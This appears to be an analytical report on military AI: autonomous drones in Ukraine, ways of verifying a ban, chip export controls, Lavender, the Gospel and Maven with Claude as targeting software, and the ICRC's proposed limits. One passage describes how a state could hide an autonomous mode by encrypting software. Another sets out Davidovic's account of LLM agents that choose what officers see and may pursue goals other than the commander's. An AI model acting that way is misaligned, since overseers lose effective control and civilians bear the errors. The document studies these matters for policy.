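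In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. According to DroneXL, Ukraine has so far had people choose the targets for its long-range strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. This is a policy that the drones' construction does not enforce.

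### One aircraft in several legal categories

If a treaty allowed drones that track targets but banned drones that search for them, an inspector examining a V2U couldn't tell which kind it was. Its software can reportedly pick targets, but its operators can also fly it by hand over the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media. The same drone can therefore be remote-controlled on one flight and possibly autonomous on the next. The Bumblebee can also work with or without a pilot, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

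Modules pose a further difficulty for the hardware-centred framing, because manufacturers sell autonomy separately from the aircraft. CSIS describes compact chips with preinstalled software that fit small FPV drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. Companies train small models on small datasets so that they can update and retrain them quickly. The Fourth Law makes a $300 module that detects Shaheds, Russia's Iranian-designed long-range drones, for the pilots of interceptor drones. The company plans to add "an automatic strike-decision mechanism", according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*. Few people would object to automating the decision to ram a Shahed, but a developer could use much the same architecture with a model that recognises trucks.

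A tracking drone with a weak computer may need new hardware, not just an update, before it can search reliably. The Institute for the Study of War lists terminal guidance and target locking among the narrow tasks that don't need much processing power, and most developers use a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Searching needs more processing power because the software has to interpret the whole scene, keep track of where the drone is and has been, and steer.

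A powerful computer in the wreckage is therefore a clue to what software the drone could run, but it doesn't establish what the drone did run. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukrainians found a similar module in June 2025 in a Shahed with a video guidance system, where it could have been used for terminal guidance or automatic target selection.

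### How could anyone check?

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann described this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), before most of these drones existed. They wrote that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous might take no more than flipping a software switch. They considered it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon has no such option, and thought armies would find the necessary inspection far too intrusive. They proposed verifying each attack afterwards instead of inspecting the software.

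Under their scheme, when an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control console records the video on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A tamper-proof "glass box", so called because its design is public, calculates a *hash* of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The box stores the hash with the time of the order. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.

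The console also sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires. If someone later suspects that a weapon acted by itself, the organisation can ask the state for the original record. The record has to match its hash, and the order must have come before the shot. If the state can't produce a matching record, it would need to explain why.

Terminal guidance fits this scheme because the pilot marks the target while the link still works, so the console can seal the record and transmit the code before the jamming begins. The record of the Borysivka attack would show a pilot locking on to a building. Russia could not have produced such a record for the Zaporizhzhia attack, because nobody at a console selected the propane tanks.

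Gubrud and Altmann wanted every remotely operated weapon registered and its glass box regularly inspected, which is feasible for large drones that return to base. But an FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars and would destroy its box when it exploded, and Ukraine alone built nearly two million drones in a year. An army could still put boxes on the consoles, which it reuses. Those boxes would prove that a person had marked something, but if the tracker switched from a truck to a bus in the last 20 seconds, the evidence would be destroyed with the drone.

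A sealed record would also provide little evidence of how good the decision was. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's target recognition, but Bumblebee's pamphlet advertises such recognition. A video of an operator's hands can show a click, but not whether the operator did more than accept what the software had highlighted.

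The drone's code could be read after the attack in Zaporizhzhia only because Russia had left it unencrypted. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its onboard software because Russia can copy hardware within weeks. A government that wanted to hide an autonomous mode could also encrypt its software, and could leave an antenna on the drone so that it looked remotely controlled. Wreckage can therefore reveal a violation if the government was careless, but it can't prove that a government complied.

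Gubrud and Altmann had a reply to some of this, arguing that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they add that national intelligence services should detect any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. These arguments are persuasive for an autonomous bomber but less so for software that developers can train in simulation and load on to drones an army already owns. Ukraine did, however, notice Russia's trials within weeks of their start in May 2026.

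### What controls on chips have achieved

If nobody can inspect the software, governments might control the computers it runs on. Recovered Russian weapons are an unusually good test of this idea. Militarnyi lists Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules in the Molniya, the V2U, the Shahed-136 and the S-71M, an air-launched missile. Nvidia doesn't sell the modules in Russia, and told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that violated American export controls.

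The modules get there anyway because they are consumer goods that many resellers stock. The V2U's module came inside a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203. The other parts are just as ordinary. UNITED24 Media lists a Chinese motor, GPS module and solid-state drive, a Japanese Sony light sensor and a relay from an Irish supplier. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Molniya Drone Family Expands* reports that Ukrainian intelligence names 20 Russian companies involved in making the Molniya with Chinese electronics and American-made equipment.

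Export controls have not kept this technology out of Russian weapons. They may have raised its price or forced Russia to build fewer of these drones, but investigators can't tell from the wreckage because they see only the modules that got through. China's ban on selling key drone and microelectronic parts to Ukraine suggests that restrictions can have some effect, since CSIS counts it among the pressures that shaped Ukraine's drone industry. China has an advantage over Nvidia here because it makes so many of the parts.

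Even a perfect ban on Jetson sales would only make it harder for drones to search for targets. It wouldn't stop them from tracking targets, because tracking runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer that schools use to teach programming. The ban also restricts who can buy the module, not how countries that can buy it use it.

### Limits on range, payload and sensors

Hardware still constrains what software can do. A software update can't give a drone a bigger battery or more explosive, and an inspector can weigh a warhead without seeing the drone's code. Since inspectors can't tell tracking software from search software, a treaty might use hardware limits to restrict the damage that either could do.

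Battery size is the most promising candidate, because it limits how far a searching drone can roam. At 25 metres per second, a drone with ten minutes of power left can strike anything within 15 kilometres. Halving the battery would halve that radius and cut the area at risk to a quarter. But the same limit would apply to piloted drones, and armies want more range. The Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance that costs about $500, reportedly hit Russian supply targets 110 kilometres away (Amir, 2026, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*).

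A cap on payload would limit the harm from each mistake, but it would have to be very low to affect the V2U, which carries up to 3.5 kilograms, or the Lupynis-10, which carries up to four. Even the small drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people.

Good sensors are expensive, so they look like a natural bottleneck. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* lists a Lupynis-10 with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias, more than twice the price of the basic version. But a pilot needs a camera as much as the software does, so a treaty could only restrict camera quality, and that might backfire. A developer told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels across. An army limited to worse cameras might give up on search, or it might keep searching and detect targets less reliably.

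Gubrud and Altmann also mention a physical rule, a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew. It would be easy to verify because inspectors would only need to check whether there was room for a person inside. The ban would cover nearly every weapon in this section, including the ones that a pilot steers all the way to the target. Ukraine's armed forces, which want to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines, would have to give up the weapons they rely on most.

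## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran: people approve what a machine proposes

Decision-support software proposes a target and an officer approves it. This reverses the order in Ukraine, where a drone pilot picks the target and may then let software guide the drone over the last few hundred metres.

### From scattered data to a list of targets

A targeting system of this kind first links records about the same person or building. A phone intercept, a drone image and an informant's report may all concern the same man but come from different agencies in different formats. The software then scores how closely the combined record resembles those of known targets, and everyone above a certain score goes on a list. An officer looks at each entry and approves or rejects it, and other staff choose the weapon and the time.

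The list can be much less accurate than the software's error rates suggest. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and the software flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else. The list will contain 1,800 fighters and 980 other people, so more than a third of the people on it are there by mistake. Non-fighters vastly outnumber fighters, much as friendly aircraft did missiles over Iraq in 2003, so even a small error rate puts many of them on the list.

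People also choose the cut-off score. If commanders want more targets, somebody can lower it, and the list will grow without any new intelligence.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has reportedly used several such systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. According to Common Dreams, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and Lavender marks people. The army has acknowledged using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. According to The Conversation, the Israeli magazine +972 had earlier reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

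Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from one investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972. It rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not an independent source.

The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. As many as 37,000 people were on Lavender's list, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. Abraham, quoted by Longreads (2024), writes that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. One officer said people often acted only as a "rubber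 stamp", spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that pace, one officer working forty-hour weeks could get through all 37,000 names in a little over five weeks.

According to the same officers, intelligence staff had checked a sample of the marked people by hand and found that Lavender had marked about one in ten wrongly. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would reveal the error if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who had been given a fighter's old phone.

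A third system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home, where an attack was much more likely to kill their relatives. Commanders, not the software, decided how many relatives the army would accept killing, and Abraham's account describes their policy as "extremely permissive". The policy would have been the same even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

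The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently under the law and its own directives.

The two descriptions of the software may be compatible, since a database that cross-checks intelligence could also produce a score. They conflict mainly over whether officers had to check each target properly and whether they did. Anonymous officers may exaggerate, or may know only their own unit's practice, but six insiders describing the same routine is substantial evidence of that routine. Their accounts can't establish that a mistake by Lavender caused any particular death.

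Faster approval seems to have been an aim. Abraham found that the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had written a book under a pen name in 2021 proposing a machine that could generate thousands of targets in a war. The book described humans as a bottleneck in finding new targets and in approving them.

### Maven and Claude in the war on Iran

The evidence about American targeting software is better, because officials have described it in public and its maker has demonstrated it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs the software's history. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data company, became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System is the project's best-known product.

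At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now draws on more. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target in live drone or satellite video. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a box and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

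Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a large language model. Such models are trained on enormous amounts of text and can interpret and answer requests in ordinary language. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask the combined system for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

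The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day works out at one target every 86 seconds, but approving each target may have taken longer, because many people were working at once and planners had probably chosen some of the targets long before the war.

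Officials have confirmed the outline. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said in March that its forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and Stanley described what Maven did. Much less is certain about Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, says the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, adds that the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether attacks were legal. If true, that would be the most troubling use, because software would be helping to make a judgement that the law requires commanders to make.

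People can also easily credit Claude with what the larger system does. Defense One (2026) corrected a claim that the military had built many core decisions around a "Claude-based system", noting that Claude was one part of Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* observes that the armed forces of China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain also use AI in targeting, and that the scale and pace were new in Iran.

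On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Many people blamed AI. Klare reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. Klare also writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but calls AI's role unclear. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error.

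The public evidence doesn't support calling Minab an AI strike. If the maps were the cause, an officer using paper files could have made the same mistake. But the case does show that human approval is a weak safeguard when the approver's information is wrong and nothing on the screen contradicts it.

### Why neither usual question catches these systems

A rule about autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to Lavender or Maven, because neither is a weapon, and the bombs and missiles used on the targets they propose don't choose those targets themselves. An inspector would find ordinary office servers and screens.

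A rule requiring a human in the loop would apply, and both armies could say they complied, because a person approves each attack. On the officers' account, Lavender's approvers were not much better placed than Article 36's operator with the fire button, because they checked only one fact, which barely helped them judge whether the person was a fighter.

Yuval Shany's remedy was to apply the standard of meaningful human control to targeting software as well. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu had proposed a bigger change in 2019, which was to stop organising the debate around autonomy. Treating autonomy as the defining feature puts the weapon somewhere between an agent and an object, so lawyers argue about who controls it, who is liable for it and whether it can comply with the law. Liu thought this argument had stalled because legal doctrine could take it no further.

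Liu suggested two other ways of looking at the same technology. A *networks* approach focuses on the connections among the people, sensors, databases and weapons that produce an attack. A *systems* approach focuses on how the whole behaves, including effects that none of the parts would produce alone. Liu argued that the autonomy framing raises the easiest problems, because lawyers can at least recognise them as legal problems. The other two approaches raise what Liu called legal mysteries, for which the law has no ready response. Liu still thought that together they made a powerful case for a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons.

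Seen as a network, the process around Lavender involves many people, each of whom could say that the important decision lay elsewhere. Somebody chose the examples of known militants from which the software learned, somebody set the cut-off score, and commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept. An officer spent 20 seconds on the name, and a pilot released the bomb. The systems approach shows how checks could end up taking 20 seconds without anyone having ordered it, because a lower cut-off produces more names and leaves less time for each. More mistakes then get through.

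Liu's approaches describe these cases much better than the question of autonomy does. The remedy, a moratorium on autonomous weapons, fits them less well because it would leave Lavender and Maven running. "Mystery" may be too strong a word, because commanders already have a duty to verify targets as far as feasible, and a military lawyer can ask about a cut-off score or an error rate as readily as about a bomb's fuse. Finding one person to hold responsible is harder when many people each made a small, defensible choice, and Liu's pessimism about that seems justified.

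### Agents that choose what the officer sees

An officer using Lavender could in principle have asked for the raw intelligence. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, April 2026) argues that some newer software makes even a conscientious officer's judgement ineffective. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, is writing about agents based on language models. The model in such an agent can operate other tools, such as databases and sensors. It interprets an instruction, plans steps, carries them out, examines the results and repeats the process until it determines that the task is complete.

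Suppose a commander thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the agent which one. The agent compares the video feeds, finds that three cameras recorded a patch of blue like the hostage's clothing, and names a truck and gives its reasons. Nobody had programmed it to look for blue, whereas older software would have needed someone to specify the relevant signals in advance.

Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful for combining intelligence, and argues that each also moves judgement away from people. *Initiative* lets the agent determine when to consult a person, so it can send a drone for another look or settle for less certainty without asking anyone. *Interpretation* lets it reconcile a blurred image with an intercepted message, in ways that may be impossible to reconstruct. A *goal-oriented* agent breaks an order into smaller tasks and changes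 them as events develop, so it may pursue something other than what the commander meant. Its *dynamic memory* of earlier operations may lead it to treat two situations differently when they look identical to the officer.

The argument then depends on Davidovic's minimum standard for human judgement, which is that a person's reasoning must help explain why an attack happened. Requiring that person's approval for the attack is not enough. Why an army hit one building and not the one next to it usually depends on how somebody selected and combined the intelligence. If an agent did that, its work is the main explanation for the attack, even though an officer signed the order.

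Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. The police tell the prosecutor that the accused was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leave out a video that proves an alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent person. That omission explains the mistake much better than the prosecutor's signature does.

Davidovic argues that although people design and test these agents, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can adequately explain the result once an agent revises its own plan in response to events. Live supervision wouldn't solve this, because only another AI system could keep up with the agent. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the software appeared to be working, not whether the target was lawful.

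The comparison with the prosecutor supports a narrower conclusion than Davidovic draws. Commanders have always depended on analysts who decide what to leave out, and Ekelhof's bomber pilots depended on a whole organisation. By Davidovic's standard, much of the commanders' and pilots' judgement was ineffectual too. But an investigator can ask the police officer why the video was missing. An agent can also explain an omission when asked, but its explanation may not match what led to the omission. An army that hands this work to an agent therefore loses a person at that step who understood the choice and can answer for it.

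An army could partly measure how ineffectual the final judgement becomes by mixing targets it knows to be wrong into an agent's proposals and counting how many its officers reject. If they reject most of them, their judgement still prevents some errors. Experiments on automation bias suggest that the results would vary with the officers' skill and their trust in the software. The same test would work for Lavender, and it would not require access to the agent's reasoning.

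Davidovic concedes that nobody outside the armed forces knows how far they have gone in adopting such agents. There is no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, is built around one. But the American military is fairly clearly moving towards them. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promised to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and CSIS lists a tool called Maven Agent Studio among Maven's features.

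Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents would be unrealistic and wants governments to rely less on human judgement where it can't be effective, because final sign-off by a person is then "window-dressing" that distracts from better safeguards. Those would include tougher testing, limits written in ordinary code that no language model interprets, and a cap on how many steps may separate a human judgement from the attack. Engineers already know how to work on the first two. The cap would be hard to write into a rule because Davidovic offers no way to measure the distance between the judgement and the attack.

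### The case for using the software

Armies adopted these systems because the old methods could not handle the volume of data. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded video around the clock, and some of it was never watched. In 2022 a satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven in its early years, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

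Better information helps armies meet their legal duty to take precautions. An officer who can see recent images, intercepts and the location of civilians on one map is better placed to verify a target than one who has to collect printouts from separate terminals. Software that compared old maps with new satellite images might detect a new playground at a barracks. An army that could run such a check before an attack but didn't would arguably not have done everything feasible.

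CSIS goes further, concluding that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on features that let people check the software's labels, not on any count of errors. It also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Such a small team leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. An army can use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and the published figures from Iran give only the number of targets, so they don't show whether the checks became more careful.

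Commanders remain bound by IHL whatever software they use, so a government can also argue that new rules are unnecessary. If 20 seconds is too little to verify a target, approving it that quickly is already unlawful, and the remedy is to enforce the existing law. The existing law does apply, but it only requires commanders to do what is "feasible" to verify a target. That depends on the circumstances, and an army with thousands of names to review will say that 20 seconds was all it had. It would find it harder to excuse breaching a specific duty to examine the underlying intelligence.

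The scope of any new rule is a more serious difficulty. Maven alone draws on 179 sources. A treaty covering every source that influenced an attack would extend to maps, weather forecasts, fuel records and probably email, and so to almost all military computing. No government with a large army would accept such a treaty, and inspectors could not check compliance.

A narrower rule could cover only software that names or ranks particular people or places as targets. It would apply to Lavender, the Gospel and Maven's target lists, but not to a weather forecast. It could require the approving officer to consult at least one recent source that the software hadn't used, and require the army to measure how often its lists are wrong. Consulting a recent source might have helped in Minab, because a recent photograph could have shown a school, even though the rule wouldn't cover the map.

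Such software can record who opened which file and for how long, which is better evidence of human involvement than investigators could get from a drone's wreckage. But the army keeps those records and usually classifies them. A parliamentary committee or a military prosecutor might see them, but a foreign government almost certainly wouldn't. The 20-second figure became public only because officers talked to a journalist.

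### Separate talks on military AI

Until late 2024, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons, according to UNIDIR. That year the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, which South Korea and the Netherlands had proposed. The two countries had already hosted summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. These summits include companies and researchers as well as governments, and their results are not binding. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that only 35 of 80 states at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, signed its recommendations, which included assessing the risks more closely. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

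The UN's December 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, and called a three-day meeting for 2026. The United States had supported the 2024 text but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States objected to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

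The meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, and the US stayed away. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that speakers discussed Maven and decision-support systems directly. They considered measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They agreed on none of these, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding.

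Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that most governments there wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to all states. It suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since each could block an outcome it disliked. The same arrangement has held up the talks on autonomous weapons.

In October, UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI and began work on voluntary guidelines for the companies that build it. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do but said that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had helped fund the centre that runs it. On 30 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a third resolution with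 171 states in favour. Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI.

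## The Red Cross proposal to limit targets, area and duration

The talks on military AI have not yet produced a binding rule on targeting. In May 2021, the ICRC gave governments a detailed proposal for a treaty on weapons that attack by themselves. The treaty would limit what these weapons may target, where and for how long. The proposal does not cover decision-support software such as Lavender or Maven.

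The ICRC had asked for international limits since 2015 without saying whether they should be law, policy or shared practice. The ICRC (2021) chose binding law and made three recommendations:

- ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- ban autonomous weapons that target people
- restrict all the others by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation of use, and require that people can supervise them and switch them off

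In 2021 the ICRC gave two strict limits only as examples: attacking only "military objectives by nature", and operating only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC made both limits requirements and also asked for a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism wherever a person can't supervise the weapon and intervene. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers treaty language for the ban on targeting people and the limit on target types, because the draft then before the Geneva group contained neither.

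### The two bans

The first ban builds on the existing law against indiscriminate weapons. A commander who can't foresee what will set a weapon off can't direct it at a specific target, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". The ban would probably cover a weapon whose software keeps learning after launch in ways that change what it attacks.

The ICRC also lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. That could cover nearly every drone that recognises targets by camera, because developers train the software on examples instead of writing out what a tank looks like. But the ICRC requires only "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects and doesn't say how much testing would provide it, so an army with good test results could argue that its drone complies.

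The ban on targeting people would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which is wording borrowed from the mine treaty. It would also cover any whose target profile represents people in some other way. The main legal reason is that a person can gain protection from attack within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. There is also no agreed signal for surrender. Some governments regard a white flag as surrender, and others as a request to talk.

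Civilians are no easier to classify. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, but one who steals them to sell remains protected, and a camera can't detect the thief's motive. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that such weapons reduce a human life to sensor data, and warns that police forces and criminals might acquire them too.

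### Military objectives by nature

Under the law, an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars qualify by nature. A hill can qualify by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if it temporarily houses troops. The hill, the bridge and the hotel can all lose this status without changing physically.

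The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to transport soldiers. The bus can be a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard. If someone launches an autonomous weapon during that time and the bus then drops off the soldiers and resumes carrying passengers, it still matches the target profile because its shape, speed and engine heat haven't changed. A tank would have remained a military objective throughout. Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack the tank but never the bus, even with soldiers on board.

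A comparison by the international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, helps to explain why some target profiles are safer than others. A Harpy detects the signal of a hostile radar, the same feature that defines its lawful targets. Software that has learned to recognise artillery from images relies on features that usually accompany artillery, and is only as reliable as that association. Restricting such software to artillery would deal with the problem of the bus, but the weapon might still mistake farm machinery for a howitzer.

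### Article 36 and the sensor process

Article 36 arrived at a similar scheme by asking what the weapon's user specifies. An artillery crew chooses where and when a shell will land. Someone who lays a mine or launches a Harpy chooses what kind of thing to strike, but the exact place and time depend on what the sensor detects. In its paper on target profiles, Article 36 uses the term "sensor-analysis-force process" for the steps from sensor reading to strike.

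Article 36 would regulate this process wherever it occurs, including when the sensor and the gun are on different vehicles. Its rules would cover a simple fuse as well as a neural network. In *Autonomy in weapons systems*, Moyes (2020) doubts that a single label such as "lethal autonomous weapons" is useful and instead lists things to manage, including what matches the profile, whether the profile can change during an attack, how long the process runs and how many strikes it allows.

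A target profile only approximates the intended target. A common type of anti-vehicle mine explodes under a pressure of more than 150 kilograms, which is meant to represent a vehicle. But Article 36 cites 2001 research from Loughborough University which found that a skipping child can quite easily exceed that pressure. A commander therefore needs to know everything that matches the profile, not just the intended target. If a weapon detects the heat of vehicle engines, testing it only on armoured vehicles would not show how it responds to a delivery van.

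Article 36 (2019) proposed much the same two bans that the ICRC adopted in 2021, along with obligations for all other systems. Its ban on weapons too complex to control would cover weapons whose target profiles change during use without a commander's approval. It would also cover weapons whose profiles are built by machine learning, if commanders can't tell which characteristics the weapon responds to.

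Article 36 warns that training a weapon to recognise ambulances and hold its fire would reverse a legal presumption. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that an object is civilian, whereas a weapon with a list of protected objects treats everything else that matches its target profile as a target. It might fail to recognise an ambulance covered in mud, which has the same legal protection as a clean one. Armies that trusted the feature might also use the weapon in places they would otherwise avoid.

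The proposal covers weapons that fire on sensor data, so it excludes software that recommends targets to an officer. Article 36 has since called for separate rules on that software. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) want states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until such rules exist.

### How a smaller area acts as control

An illustration with invented figures shows how these limits can protect civilians when nobody is watching the weapon. Suppose a drone searches for armoured vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in every thousand for a target. The expected number of false matches is then:

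area × civilian vehicles per square kilometre × false-match rate

| Area searched | Civilian vehicles per square kilometre | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 square kilometres | 5 (countryside) | 0.02 |
| 400 square kilometres | 5 (countryside) | 2 |
| 4 square kilometres | 500 (city) | 2 |
| 400 square kilometres | 500 (city) | 200 |

The drone and its software are the same in every row. The commander can expect one false match every fifty missions in the small rural area and two every mission in the large one. By choosing the smaller area before launch, the commander reduces the expected number of false matches a hundredfold.

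The calculation assumes that the drone examines each vehicle once. Duration matters because traffic moves. If a new set of vehicles enters the area every hour, keeping the drone active for ten hours multiplies each figure by about ten. The commander's information also gets older.

A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage but doesn't make the strikes more accurate. Suppose the large city area contains ten enemy armoured vehicles and the drone recognises them all. It would then have 210 possible matches, 200 of them civilian. If it attacked one at random, it would hit a civilian vehicle about 95% of the time. In the large rural area with the same ten targets, the figure would be about 17%.

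Another advantage of reducing the area is that it works even if nobody knows the false-match rate. Cluster munitions failed to explode far more often in combat than manufacturers' figures indicated, and false-match rates could be underestimated in the same way. Whatever the true rate, searching a hundredth of the area should produce about a hundredth of the errors if the density of traffic is the same.

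Real errors would be less evenly spread than in this illustration. If one model of lorry resembles a troop carrier, the software may mistake nearly every lorry of that model for a target. The formula also omits civilians standing next to a correctly identified tank, which is one reason the ICRC wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether.

Some weapons already have very tight limits. The SMArt 155 artillery shell searches about 0.035 square kilometres. At the same invented false-match rate, there would be about one false match for every 57 shells fired into the city. The Harpy is much less confined. It can search for two and a half hours, according to a comparison Sari cites, although its targets are much easier to tell from civilian objects.

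### Ships, deserts and cities

The limits are easiest to accept where they matter least, such as on the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas. The ICRC gives this as an example of a place where an army can manage the risks. But much of today's fighting takes place in towns, where the rule about civilians would forbid almost any use of an autonomous weapon. The limit on target types also causes difficulty when enemy soldiers travel in ordinary trucks, and it might even encourage them to do so.

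The ICRC would reply that these are the cases in which the weapon is most likely to kill the wrong people. Its example is a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A pilot could still attack the truck with an ordinary drone, or with one that tracks a target the pilot has marked, which the ICRC doesn't count as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may already require an army to choose a weapon that allows a person to intervene, if one is available and would reduce the harm to civilians.

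This reply is persuasive for attacks but less so for defence. Read literally, the rule about civilians would stop a city from protecting itself with an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun would have civilians all around it. The ICRC presumably doesn't intend this, since it cites supervised guns of this kind as evidence that armies already accept limits. A treaty would need an exception for these guns or a looser rule about civilians.

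### What outsiders could check

Investigators can often establish what a weapon hit and where. If a treaty had limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, Russia's reported choice of propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia as targets would have breached it, however carefully an officer had considered the decision. But the rule would apply only if the weapon was autonomous, and a government could claim that a pilot had picked the target, which the wreckage may not disprove.

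Limits on area and duration are harder to observe because they are usually settings in software. If a drone explodes two kilometres from its launch point, its software may have limited its search to two square kilometres or to two hundred. The number of strikes can be easier to check. Anyone can verify from a drone's design that it destroys itself in its first attack and so can't make a second.

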